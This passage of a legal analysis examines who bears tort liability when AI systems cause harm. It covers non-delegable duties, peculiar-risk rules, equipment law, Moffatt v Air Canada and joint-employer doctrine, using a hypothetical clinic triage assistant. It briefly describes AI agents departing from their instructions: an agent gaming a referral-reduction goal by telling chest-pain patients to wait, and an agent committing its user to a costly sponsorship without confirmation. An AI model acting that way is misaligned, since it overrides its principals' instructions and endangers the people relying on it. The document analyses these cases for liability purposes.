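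The Court of Appeal narrowed the rule in 2008 in *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (Burnton, 2008), a case about a fire at a recycling plant under construction in Leicester. Welders were modifying a rotating drum designed to break up waste. A spark ignited combustible material in the drum, and the fire broke out while they were on a tea break. The Swedish firm that supplied the drum had hired the welders' employer and had no staff in the country. By the time of the appeal, both the welders' employer and the contractor responsible for site safety were insolvent.

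The trial judge held the Swedish firm liable because welding near combustible material that nobody had wetted was "ultra-hazardous". The Court of Appeal reversed. According to Estates Gazette's report of the *Biffa* appeal, the judges thought it irrational to count what made the welding dangerous while ignoring the precautions that would have made it safe. The relevant activity was simply welding, which is not especially dangerous. The court could not overrule *Honeywill*, but according to WLR Daily's summary of *Biffa* (2008), it limited the rule to activities that are "exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions were taken".

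Very little work meets that test. CMS's *Construction sites*, a law-firm note from the time, says it is hard to think of any ordinary building work that does. Keating Chambers' *Tinseltime Limited v Eryl Roberts and others* (2011) reports that the High Court rejected a claimant's argument in 2011 that the limit did not apply to the tort of nuisance. In *Woodland*, Sumption suggested that the distinction between ordinary and extraordinary hazards might be "ripe for re-examination". CMS reports that in Australia, the New South Wales Court of Appeal held in *Transfield v Hall* (2008) that there is no longer any non-delegable duty for ultra-hazardous work.

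*Biffa* solved a real problem, since a judge who adds enough surrounding facts to the description of a job can make almost any job sound dangerous. But it also left the rule covering few cases, because careless contractors have usually skipped a precaution that would have made the work safe, and *Biffa* excuses the hirer in those cases.

Some American rules have a similar limit. Under section 58 of the Restatement (Third), as Powers quotes it, a hirer is vicariously liable for harm from an "abnormally dangerous activity", which is one that carries a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and is not in common use. Iowa's judges read section 427 of the older Restatement in much the same way. Section 416, by contrast, covers work that is dangerous *unless* someone takes special precautions. The welding in Leicester might have qualified under that section.

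A hirer in England may still be liable if it knows that a contractor is working dangerously and condones it. The defendant relied on an exception of this kind in *Willmott Dixon Construction Ltd v Robert West Consulting Ltd*, a dispute about underpinning a party wall reported by Estates Gazette. A deployer that kept using a product after learning that its supplier had stopped safety testing could face the same argument.

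### California's different rule for the contractor's own workers

California has also moved toward protecting hirers, but only against claims by the people who do the contracted work. The change began with *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), in which a roofing company's employee was burned while carrying hot tar up a ladder. He sued the property owner under the peculiar risk rule. He was already entitled to workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays injured employees without proof of fault and in exchange generally bars them from suing their employer.

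The Supreme Court of California rejected his claim against the owner. The court later explained in *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998) that the claim would have exposed an owner who did nothing to create the risk to greater liability than the roofing company whose negligence caused the injury. The owner had probably also paid for the workers' compensation insurance through the price of the job.

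The Supreme Court of California's *Seabright Ins. v. US Airways* (2011) extended this reasoning to duties under safety regulations. US Airways hired a contractor to maintain a luggage conveyor at San Francisco airport. The conveyor lacked safety guards that the regulations required, and it caught the arm of one of the contractor's employees. The majority held that a business that hires a contractor presumptively delegates to it any duty to keep the contractor's workers safe on the job, including duties set by regulation. *Maloney* did not help the injured worker because, the majority reasoned, a non-delegable duty must exist before the hirer engages the contractor, and any duty US Airways owed to this contractor's workers arose only because of the contract.

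Justice Werdegar agreed that US Airways should win because nobody had shown how the accident happened, but she objected to the new presumption. A 1999 statute allows California to cite one employer for hazards that endanger another employer's workers. Werdegar saw the statute as clear evidence that the legislature did not want employers to delegate those duties, and she feared that the ruling would make workplaces less safe.

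Injured workers can still sue the hirer in some situations:

- **Retained control.** The hirer kept control over part of the work and used it in a way that "affirmatively contributed" to the injury. Merely having the power to intervene is not enough.
- **Concealed hazard.** The hirer failed to warn the contractor of a hidden danger.
- **Unsafe equipment.** The hirer supplied the equipment that caused the injury.

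A hirer cannot use *Privette* against an injured bystander. In *Kinsman v. Unocal* (2005), the court observed that judges have "severely limited" a hirer's ability to pass on responsibility for bystanders. Suppose a warehouse hires a firm to maintain its AI-guided robots. The warehouse can rely on *Privette* if a robot crushes the firm's technician, but not if it hits a visiting customer. A California clinic could not use *Privette* against the patient with chest pain either, because the patient is not one of the developer's workers and the clinic's duty to the patient does not depend on its contract with the developer.

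### Which AI systems are like brakes?

Section 423 applies to an activity that threatens death or serious injury unless someone carefully maintains the equipment. The software in the delivery company's van clearly qualifies. Software that sets the dose on a drug pump or controls the pressure in a chemical plant probably does too. The clinic's triage assistant is less clear, because it only gives advice that the patient can ignore, but a wrong answer about chest pain can kill. The refund chatbot does not qualify, because its errors don't threaten death or serious injury.

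Liability also depends on whose activity it is. The Restatement does not make a firm liable when the trucker it hires neglects the trucker's own brakes, but Rath was liable because she was driving her own car. A clinic that runs a triage assistant for its patients is in Rath's position, while one whose outside accountants use a chatbot to prepare its tax return is more like the firm that hired the trucker.

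Traynor's reasons apply to some deployers better than others. The delivery company benefits from the van, chooses the software and can buy insurance. A large hospital group might also get an indemnity from a supplier, but a small clinic probably could not get one from a major developer. Traynor's point about having a defendant who can pay is strongest when the supplier is a start-up.

A deployer's lawyer could point out that in Maloney a statute required working brakes. Without an equally specific legal duty, section 424 does not apply and there is no presumption of negligence for the deployer to rebut. New AI statutes could create such a duty.

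In *Clark*, the owner could avoid liability for a hidden defect that was already there when he bought the car. If a clinic licenses a model that the developer released with a known flaw, that flaw looks like a defect present at purchase, and the clinic would avoid liability under *Clark* if a reasonable inspection would not have found it. If the developer later updates the model and makes it worse at recognizing heart attacks, the developer looks more like the mechanic who botched the overhaul. With an API, these cases are hard to tell apart because the developer keeps running and changing the model after the sale.

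### Hidden flaws in a model the deployer cannot inspect

A deployer with no access to a model's weights might fairly compare itself to someone facing a concealed hazard. The California exception makes a hirer liable because it knew about the danger and did not warn the contractor. In AI, the developer is the contractor but usually has the knowledge, so the exception's reasoning points to the developer. A developer that knows its model plays down chest pain is in much the same position as a landowner who knows about a hidden pit, and the clinic using the model resembles the visiting contractor who needs a warning. The clinic is in the landowner's position if it has the information, for example if it knows that its patient records are full of errors and connects the model to them without telling the supplier.

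A hidden flaw may excuse the clinic from liability for ordinary negligence, as it excused Rath. But the flaw is no defense to a non-delegable duty if someone whose work the duty covers was careless. The clinic also has to show that the flaw was hidden from it. Only a mechanic could have found Rath's worn hose, but a clinic can test its assistant with a few hundred invented messages about chest pain before patients use it. The test requires no access to the model's weights, and a clinic that skipped it might well be negligent itself.

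The exception for retained control fits the clinic better, because its staff delete the instruction to refer urgent cases. That is closer to the "affirmative" contribution that California requires than to a failure to supervise.

### Should some uses of AI count as peculiar risks?

The best argument for treating some uses this way is that the deployer chooses where to put the model. A clinic, for example, decides to let a general-purpose model answer people who may be having heart attacks. It knows that this use needs special precautions, such as automatic referral for certain symptoms or a nurse who reviews the answers. Section 416 would make the clinic liable if a supplier it hired to build those precautions failed to do so, even if the contract required them. The clinic would therefore have a reason to check the supplier's work.

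The main argument against keeping such duties with the hirer comes from *Van Fossen*. A contractor's employee at an Iowa power plant came home with asbestos dust on his clothes. His wife washed them for years and died of a cancer associated with asbestos. The court held that the plant's owners owed her no duty to warn. It reasoned that asbestos was gravely dangerous, but a careful contractor would have taken routine precautions such as laundering the clothes at work. The court added that businesses hire contractors largely for expertise they lack. If hirers had to learn enough to supervise every contractor, they would pay a great deal for little extra safety. The same would be true of a clinic that had to hire machine-learning engineers to check its developer's work.

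That argument is weaker for precautions the deployer understands better than the developer does. A clinic knows which symptoms are urgent and whether a nurse is on duty at night, but it knows much less about how to train a model. A court could sensibly treat the missing referral rule as a peculiar risk of medical triage and leave liability for an obscure training error with the developer. *Deitrich* suggests that some judges would not treat even the missing rule as a peculiar risk, since telling a patient with chest pain to seek help is ordinary medical care, whether a person or a model gives the advice.

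Treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity would be a much bigger step. Under section 58, as Powers quotes it, liability depends on whether the activity caused the harm, and the quoted wording doesn't require anyone to have been careless. That could help the patient when both firms took care and the model failed anyway. A model that sometimes fails dangerously despite everyone's best efforts fits one part of the test better than welding does, but an ordinary chatbot would probably fail the other part because it is in common use.

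Renee Henson argued in a 2024 article, which Ramakrishnan cites, that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities should cover catastrophic harm from AI. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to people who do not pay for it. That objection is stronger against strict liability for all foundation models than against strict liability for a few exceptionally dangerous uses, such as letting a model run experiments on lethal viruses. Such a use is hardly common, and it might remain dangerous even if the lab were careful.

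## Whether an AI model is a delegate or a piece of equipment

A clinic with a non-delegable duty is liable for the negligence of whoever it entrusts with the work. This rule is easy to apply when the clinic hires a nursing company, but when it uses an AI triage assistant, a court must first decide who was negligent. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be negligent in law. The developer can be, but it trained one model for thousands of customers, may never have heard of this clinic, and looks more like a stethoscope manufacturer than a supplier of nurses. English law treats those two kinds of business very differently, and the leading case on the distinction concerns a steel tool.

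### The tool that was too hard

In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a maintenance fitter was knocking out a metal key with a hammer and a drift, a type of steel bar, when a particle of metal flew off the drift into his eye. The manufacturer had carelessly made the drift too hard, as Anderson explains in the case note *Employer's Liability for Defective Equipment*. No reasonable inspection would have revealed the flaw. The fitter's employer had bought the drift from a reputable supplier, which had bought it from the manufacturer, also a reputable firm. Commercial Motor reported that the employer had owned it for seven years. The fitter already had a judgment against the manufacturer and wanted one against his employer as well.

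His lawyers argued that the personal duty employers owe their workers, which the House of Lords had recognized in *Wilsons & Clyde Coal*, made the employer liable for anyone who had been careless in producing the tool. The House of Lords unanimously disagreed. Viscount Simonds accepted that an employer cannot escape its duty by getting an expert to perform it, but he called extending this to goods bought in the market "a jump that would unhorse any rider". He asked where liability would stop in a supply chain that might begin with "the delving of the raw material of manufacture in a distant continent". The manufacturer had made and sold a tool rather than doing the employer's job.

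The judges were less clear about what does count as delegation. Lord Reid would have held an employer liable for a contractor's bad workmanship if the contractor was carrying out the employer's own duty and doing work that the employer's staff might normally do, at least if a reasonable inspection would reveal the defect. Lord Keith said only that merely buying from a merchant is not delegation, and Lord Morton thought the same about buying directly from the manufacturer. Anderson objected that this could produce an arbitrary line. An employer who buys a drift from the manufacturer's stock is not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, but may well be liable if the manufacturer has run out and makes one specially for the order.

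Many AI systems are partly stock and partly made to order. The developer's general-purpose model is stock. An intermediate firm that fine-tunes the model on the clinic's records and writes its referral rules is doing work to order, similar to what the clinic's own staff might have done. Under Lord Reid's test, the clinic could be liable for the intermediate firm's carelessness but not for the developer's, even if both contributed to the same wrong answer.

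If a court treated the whole assistant like the drift, a clinic that chose the product sensibly and tested it would not be liable to the patient for a flaw the developer knew about and ignored. The patient would have to sue the developer.

### What Parliament changed in 1969

Parliament reversed the result in *Davie* for employees with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If a defect in equipment that an employer provides for its business injures an employee at work, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the Act treats the injury as also due to the employer's negligence. The employee does not have to identify the third party, and the employer keeps any claim for contribution.

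The Act applies whether or not the manufacturer was a delegate. Suppose a nurse at the clinic asks the assistant how to clean up a spilled chemical, and the answer leads to burns because of a flaw the developer knew about but ignored. If the assistant counts as equipment, the clinic must compensate the nurse even though the clinic itself was careful. The Act does not cover the patient with chest pain, who is not an employee, so the same flaw could make the clinic liable to the nurse but not to the patient.

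The nurse also would not have to work out whether the developer or an intermediate firm was at fault, which helps when no firm sees the whole supply chain. But the nurse could recover under the Act only if somebody was at fault.

It is uncertain whether software is "equipment". The Act's definition includes machinery, vehicles, aircraft and clothing, and the House of Lords later held that a whole ship qualified. *Defining "equipment" under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969* (Jackson and Ascough, 2025) reports that very few judgments consider what counts as equipment. One of them, *Chuhan v Dechert LLP* (2025), concerned a door handle with a bolt that was allegedly 8 millimeters too short, so it offers little guidance on chatbots. Software that controls a machine would probably fall within the Act more easily than software that only gives advice.

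### Whose negligence?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's consultation draft on AI liability did not discuss non-delegable duties, as Mills & Reeve notes. The final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), gives the example of a National Health Service (NHS) trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust cannot escape liability to a patient by arguing that a defect in the tool was the developer's fault. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that the Taskforce takes this view because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare that the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

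The Taskforce therefore puts diagnostic AI closer to the nurse than to the drift, which fits the reasoning in *Woodland*.

Two summaries of the statement by lawyers leave unclear whether the duty-holder would be liable if both it and the developer had been careful. Mandagere describes a defect that is the developer's fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says more broadly that the duty-holder is likely to be liable for AI-caused harm that it had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

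A court could answer in three ways. It could treat the developer as the clinic's delegate and ask whether the developer was careless in training, testing or releasing the model. It could judge the assistant's answer as if a nurse had given it. Conventus Law's *New world order* comes close to this view when it says that a trust must meet the ordinary medical standard "no matter to whom, or to what" it delegates the work. Or it could treat the model as equipment, as in *Davie*. The clinic would then be liable only for its own negligence, unless there were some other basis for liability.

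The table shows whether the clinic would owe the patient damages for the $1 million loss.

| Variant | Developer is the delegate | Court judges the system like a nurse | Model is equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Developer ignored a known flaw | Yes, with a claim against the developer | Yes, with a claim against the developer | No, the patient must sue the developer |
| (b) Clinic deleted the instruction | Yes, because its own staff were careless | Yes, because its own staff were careless | Yes, because its own staff were careless |
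| (c) Both were careless | Yes, for the developer's carelessness as well as its own | Yes, for the bad answer as well as its own carelessness | Yes, but only for its own carelessness |
| (d) Neither was careless | No | Yes, if a competent nurse would have sent the patient to hospital | No, unless a strict liability rule applies |

Whether the model is a delegate or equipment matters most in variants (a) and (d). It can also matter in (c) where the law uses proportionate liability. If fault is split 60/40 between developer and clinic, a clinic that merely used defective equipment would owe $400,000 of the $1 million in damages. If it also had to answer for the developer's carelessness, it would probably owe the full $1 million.

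The three approaches also require different evidence. If the developer is the delegate, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless, probably from the developer's test records. Mandagere reports that when machine learning produced the software's behavior, the Taskforce expects courts to focus on the data used to train and test it. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very hard to predict. If the court judges the answer as it would a nurse's, the patient mainly needs the message telling them to wait.

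The clinic's chance of reimbursement also differs between variants (a) and (d). Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech old law part 2* that a trust would likely consider claiming contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. Such a claim works in (a). In (d) the developer did nothing wrong, so a clinic that pays the patient bears the whole loss unless a contract or a strict liability rule provides otherwise.

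### When software does the clinic's job

The best test of whether an AI system is a delegate or equipment is probably what job it does. A thermometer gives a nurse a reading, and the nurse decides what to do about it. An assistant that answers patients at night, with no one checking its answers, makes that decision itself. The clinic has handed over triage, as the fourth of Lord Sumption's features in *Woodland* requires.

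Many medical systems fall between delegates and equipment. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan looks like equipment, at least while a radiologist still reads the whole image. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests that the developer of such a system may owe patients its own duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. When the radiologist can't realistically catch the errors, the software is doing much of the diagnosis, and the case for treating it as equipment is weaker.

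How the clinic gets the model could also affect the analysis. If it uses an API, the developer's servers produce the answer when the patient writes, which looks like a service. If the clinic downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the arrangement looks more like buying equipment. But the patient sees the same assistant either way and has no say in the arrangement. A court that focuses on what the clinic undertook should therefore give this difference little weight when deciding whether the clinic must pay. The difference matters more when assessing what the developer could have done to prevent the harm.

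### Should a clinic pay less because it replaced a nurse?

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that in general people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". Suppose a clinic's nurses carelessly dismiss ten heart attacks a year, and the clinic pays $1 million for each. It then switches to software that wrongly dismisses fifteen, although the developer and the clinic both followed reasonable procedures. If those errors count as nobody's negligence, the clinic pays nothing and saves $10 million, even though its patients are less safe. If a court instead holds the software to the same standard as a nurse, the clinic pays $15 million and has good reason to keep the nurses. Under that rule, it would still save $6 million by switching to software that wrongly dismissed only four.

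A patient could reply that switching to worse software was itself careless. The Taskforce expects courts to ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. But the patient would have to prove that the software was worse, and the clinic may never have collected the data needed to show this.

Some scholars would go further and hold someone vicariously liable for the software, as an employer is for an employee. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) compares an AI system to a judgment-proof agent and argues that its principal, the human or company behind it, should pay even without fault. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can do little to avoid the accident. Lior identifies the principal as whoever controls the system, but this does not settle a dispute between a developer that controls the training and a clinic that controls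 the instructions.

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) proposes treating autonomous machines as legal agents but not legal persons, and making deployers pay for tortious harm the machines cause in the course of deployment. The argument starts from a gap in negligence law. If a machine's behavior was unforeseeable, a blameless victim may be unable to trace the injury to anyone's carelessness and will then bear the loss. Huberman was mainly concerned with machines that act physically, such as self-driving cars, but the patient in variant (d) faces the same gap.

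Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that makes up a criminal accusation to a badly designed product. They don't want courts to compare it to a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story as a journalist does. They would give each firm in the supply chain duties that depend on its role. Their principle supports holding the clinic to a nurse's standard, but it does not require treating the software as a wrongdoer.

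The Taskforce's view is that English law rules out vicarious liability for software, so a non-delegable duty is more promising. On Justice Edelman's theory in *AA*, the clinic has in effect promised that the patient will receive careful triage. A court could ask whether the patient received careful triage, and it would not have to pretend that the software is a person. This would still extend the law, because both *Woodland* and *AA* require someone to have been careless. Existing authority therefore gives more support to treating the developer as the delegate than to judging the system as a nurse would be judged.

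### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability for foundation models, and objects mainly to using it to make developers pay. His objections can also be used to test the idea of holding a clinic to a nurse's standard.

An employer is liable only for what an employee does within the scope of employment. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that a user sends to buy party supplies, but that starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. Treating the fraud as part of the agent's job would stretch the doctrine badly. A model also doesn't act on its developer's behalf once someone has downloaded its weights and put it to their own use, so a careless developer would escape liability. These are problems for a rule about developers, but they matter less for the clinic, whose liability depends on what it undertook to do for the patient.

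Ramakrishnan also sees no workable standard for a "negligent" model. Sometimes a model produces a diagnosis without any intelligible reasoning for a court to judge careless. A court might compare the model's error rate with that of doctors, but if nearly all competent doctors use that same model, it will always meet the standard. General-purpose systems are even harder to judge. If a home assistant malfunctions and burns the house down, a court can't compare it with a human who does the same job, because there is none, and he finds no principled way to choose a comparison group of other AI systems.

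For now, a court can judge a triage message by comparing it with what a competent nurse would have told a patient with those symptoms, without looking inside the model. This would not make the clinic liable for every missed heart attack, since careful nurses also miss some when the symptoms are unusual. But Ramakrishnan's circularity problem will grow as clinics adopt the same few models and fewer nurses answer messages unaided. The Taskforce's warning that professionals may be liable for *failing* to use AI could speed this up. Courts might then have to rely on clinical guidelines instead of ordinary practice.

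His third objection is that judging the model could lead developers to choose worse safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to keep a dangerous hacking capability away from criminals. It can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it can check users' identities and give approved users a model that complies readily. If liability depends on whether the *model* behaved carefully, the developer has some reason to choose refusal training even when identity checks would prevent as much harm or more. In another of his examples, a model wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as safe. A court might call the model negligent if it invented the answer. If it instead relied on a faulty database that the developer had connected to it, the model may have behaved reasonably, but the developer is no less to blame.

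That is a good reason not to make the model's behavior the only test. If a clinic connects its assistant to records that wrongly show a recent clean heart scan, the assistant's advice might be reasonable given those records, but that should not excuse the clinic. Judging the whole triage service, including the records and any staff checks, avoids most of this difficulty. Ramakrishnan considers a similar approach for developers, treating all the models behind one website as a single agent, and finds it strained. The approach is more natural for a clinic, because the patient relies on one service and the clinic's duty is to provide it carefully.

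Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability would fill a gap in negligence law, which usually does not cover purely financial loss. A developer that carelessly releases a model prone to fraud may owe the victims nothing unless it is vicariously liable for the model's "fraud". He would still rather extend the developer's duty of care, partly because vicarious liability would miss other careless firms in the supply chain, such as testing companies and data suppliers.

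### How a tribunal reached Air Canada

A deployer can be liable for what its chatbot tells people without any of these theories. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

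British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It found negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements on which someone reasonably relies. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, the tribunal held, and it awarded C$650.88 in damages.

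The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as a delegate because the statement was the airline's own. English courts may well reach the same result. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce thinks liability is more likely when a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it, and that the relevant negligence may lie in people's decisions about design, testing and deployment. The shop whose chatbot gave the wrong refund deadline is in much the same position as Air Canada.

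*Moffatt* is limited support for a patient in variant (d). A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal said little about what precautions a careful airline would have taken. In effect, it inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer. That inference was reasonable because the answer concerned a fixed policy that Air Canada could easily have checked. But a clinic that had tested its assistant thoroughly and kept the referral instruction could show that it took care, and the patient would then have no obvious route to damages under *Moffatt*.

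### Agents that depart from their instructions

The choice between delegate and equipment gets harder when software acts over many steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts these cases by the relationship between the person's plan and the system's actions:

- When a person controls each step, the system is a tool, and ordinary rules about defects and warnings apply.
- In collaboration, one side plans and the other carries out the plan. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the agent resembles an independent contractor. If the person follows the system's advice, the closest comparison is a professional relying on a consultant.
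- In drift, the agent substitutes a goal that the user never approved. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so complete that the employer is no longer liable.

Yao illustrates how an agent can choose its own means with the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao classes this as collaboration because the payment was still a means to the goal Heyneman had set. The developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without spending limits or confirmation. In a case of drift, Yao would free the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

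Courts would tell these cases apart by checking the agent's log for a chain of steps connecting the user's goal to the harmful act. Yao would let a court draw an adverse inference against a firm that controlled the logging and kept poor records. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests something similar for England, where the court may view the claimant's evidence more generously if a developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

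The frolic rule makes sense for someone like Heyneman, who used an agent for a personal errand, but it is a poor rule for an institution with vulnerable people in its care. Suppose the clinic puts an agent in charge of its night-time messages and tells it to reduce unnecessary referrals but always refer chest pain. The agent starts telling patients with chest pain to wait, because that lowers the number of referrals. Under Yao's test this may be collaboration, since the agent is still pursuing a goal the clinic set. If the agent had replaced that goal with one of its own, the frolic analogy would release the clinic, even though the patients would have been told to wait in both cases.

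*AA* supports the opposite conclusion, since a delegate's deliberate wrong does not release the duty-holder. If a court treats the agent's conduct like a person's, the same reasoning covers an agent that ignores its instructions. The court would also not need to decide whether the agent acted on purpose, because the clinic would be liable either way. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense, while Ayres and Balkin think current systems have none.

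The reasoning is harder to apply if only the developer can be the delegate. An agent's departure from its instructions does not prove that the developer was careless, so the patient would have to show that the developer should have tested for this behavior or prevented it. The agent's autonomy would not be much of an excuse for a careless developer. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate. California's AB 316 bars defendants from relying on a system's autonomy alone. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

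The limits the Australian judges set in *AA* would still apply, including the requirement that the victim was in the institution's care because of the delegate's role. Someone who writes to the clinic's assistant about chest pain meets that requirement if the clinic has accepted them as a patient. The stranger defrauded by the agent sent to buy party supplies does not, because the user never took charge of the stranger.

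## What joint-employer law says about shared control

A clinic that uses a model through an API shares control of it with the developer. The clinic writes the instructions, but the developer still filters answers, changes the model and decides who may use it. US labor lawyers have argued for decades about a similar arrangement, in which one firm employs the workers and another partly controls their work.

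A joint employer is a firm that the law treats as an employer of another firm's workers because it shares control over their work. It may have to bargain with their union or cover wages that the other firm failed to pay. Software is not a worker, and these rules don't compensate injured strangers, so the patient with chest pain could not use them to sue the developer. But in applying them, judges and officials have had to decide which kinds of control make a firm responsible. The rules also allow a worker to have two employers at once, whereas Mr Justice Littledale assumed in *Laugher v Pointer* that a worker must serve one master or the other.

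### Direct, indirect and reserved control

Suppose a warehouse uses temporary workers from a staffing agency. The warehouse's control is direct if its managers tell the workers how to lift boxes, and indirect if they tell the agency's supervisor, who passes the instruction on. Control is reserved if the contract lets the warehouse direct the workers but its managers never do.

For about thirty years, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections and bargaining, generally treated a firm as a joint employer only if it had exercised direct control over the workers. The Board changed this rule in *Browning-Ferris* (2015), a case about a recycling plant in California. Browning-Ferris ran the plant, and a staffing company, Leadpoint, employed the people who sorted the waste. Browning-Ferris set the speed of the sorting line, limited the workers' pay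 and could turn away anyone it did not want. The Board held, by three votes to two, that Browning-Ferris was a joint employer and that indirect or unexercised control could count.

In 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that reserved and indirect control were both relevant. But it sent the case back because the Board had not separated indirect control over the workers' conditions from the ordinary terms any customer sets for a contractor. The court left open whether reserved control could be enough on its own.

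The Board adopted a stricter rule in 2020, after its membership changed. The NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) reprints it in full. A firm must "possess and exercise" substantial direct and immediate control over at least one essential part of the job, such as pay, hiring or supervision. Indirect or reserved control can only reinforce evidence of direct control. The control must also have a regular or continuous effect, so occasional intervention doesn't count. A firm supervises another's workers if it tells them how to do the job, but not if it only gives routine instructions about what to do and when.

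After another change of members, the Board tried to return to the *Browning-Ferris* approach. Its 2023 rule would have made reserved or indirect control enough for joint-employer status, as McDermott's *Department of Labor proposes new joint-employer standard* (2026) explains. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2024, before it took effect. The judge thought it would make almost any business that contracts for labor a joint employer, because almost every such contract indirectly affects the workers' conditions.

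### The rules in late 2026

The 2020 rule therefore governs union matters. On February 27, 2026, the Board put the rule's text back into the federal regulations. One member, David Prouty, accepted that the Texas ruling required this but still thought the 2020 test was wrong.

The Service Employees International Union is challenging the 2020 rule in the D.C. Circuit. According to Fox Rothschild (2026), the union argues that under the common law, a reserved right to control workers is enough to make a company a joint employer, even if the company never uses it. The International Franchise Association (2026) and other business groups want the court to dismiss the challenge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), one of those groups, argues that the case belongs in a district court first, and lists it as pending. The D.C. Circuit may answer the question it left open in 2018, unless it decides it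 lacks jurisdiction.

The Labor Department, which enforces minimum wage and overtime law, has no joint-employer rule in force. It rescinded its 2020 rule in 2021 and proposed a new test in April 2026 (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The test has four main factors: whether a firm hires or fires the worker, substantially controls the schedule or conditions of work, sets the pay, and keeps the employment records. Control that a firm reserves but doesn't use could count, but for less than control it exercises. The test was still a proposal in July (HR Law Watch, 2026). In November the department completed a rule on the separate question of whether someone is an employee at all, *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026).

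### Brand standards and daily work

Franchises are a useful comparison for AI because a franchisor, like a developer, sets conditions for many businesses that it does not run. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a teenage employee of a Domino's franchisee said her supervisor had sexually harassed her, and she sued the franchisor as well. Domino's had detailed standards for making and delivering pizza, but the franchisee hired the staff, trained them about harassment and handled discipline.

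The California Supreme Court ruled for Domino's by four votes to three. The majority said that a franchisor is potentially liable only if it keeps or takes on general control over hiring, supervision, discipline and other daily workplace matters. Setting uniform standards to protect its brand is not enough. The franchisee had testified that a Domino's representative told him to get rid of the supervisor, and the dissenters thought a jury should decide how much control Domino's actually had.

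*Salazar v. McDonald's* (2019) is closer to AI because it partly concerned software. Workers at a McDonald's franchise in California claimed that McDonald's settings in a payroll system had cost them overtime. The franchisee had to use McDonald's computers to open and close each day, but it chose to use them for scheduling and payroll as well. A federal appeals court held that McDonald's was not the workers' employer under California law because its control was aimed at quality and the brand. The workers also argued that McDonald's could have prevented the violations, but the court said that the power to stop the underpayment did not prove that McDonald's was responsible for employing them, which was the legal test.

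A developer's usage policy is much like a brand standard. If the policy forbids customers from giving medical advice without human review, the developer sets a condition on the clinic's business but does not run the night-time service. A court that followed *Patterson* would probably not hold the developer liable for the actions of a clinic employee who deleted an instruction.

The developer does more than a franchisor, however. A franchisor writes the recipe and the franchisee's staff cook the food, whereas the developer's model writes each answer. For that part of the work, the developer is more like Leadpoint, which supplied the workers, and the clinic is more like Browning-Ferris, which told them what to sort. *Salazar* also does not protect a careless developer from a negligence claim, because such a claim does not depend on an employment relationship.

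### Workplace safety and the four roles

Under a policy dating from 1999, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, can cite more than one employer on a building site for the same danger. For example, a worker may fall because one firm removed a guardrail, another was supposed to replace it, and a third was in charge of the site. OSHA first determines each firm's role, then whether the firm did what that role required.

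| Role | Employer on a building site | Counterpart in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Creating | Caused the hazard | The developer, if it released a model with a known flaw; the clinic, if it deleted the referral instruction |
| Exposing | Has workers who face the hazard | The clinic, whose patients rely on the answers |
| Correcting | Has the job of fixing the hazard, for example by maintaining guardrails | The developer for built-in safeguards; an intermediate firm if the clinic pays it to maintain the referral rules |
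| Controlling | Has general authority over the site and can fix hazards or make others fix them | The clinic for the triage service; the developer for whatever it can still change or block |

A firm can have several roles at once, each with its own duties. An exposing employer that cannot fix a hazard must ask whoever can to fix it, and must warn its workers and protect them in other ways. If the danger is imminent, the employer must move them away from it. A clinic that learned its model's answers understated the seriousness of chest pain could report the problem, have a nurse check the answers, or switch the assistant off, even though it could not retrain the model.

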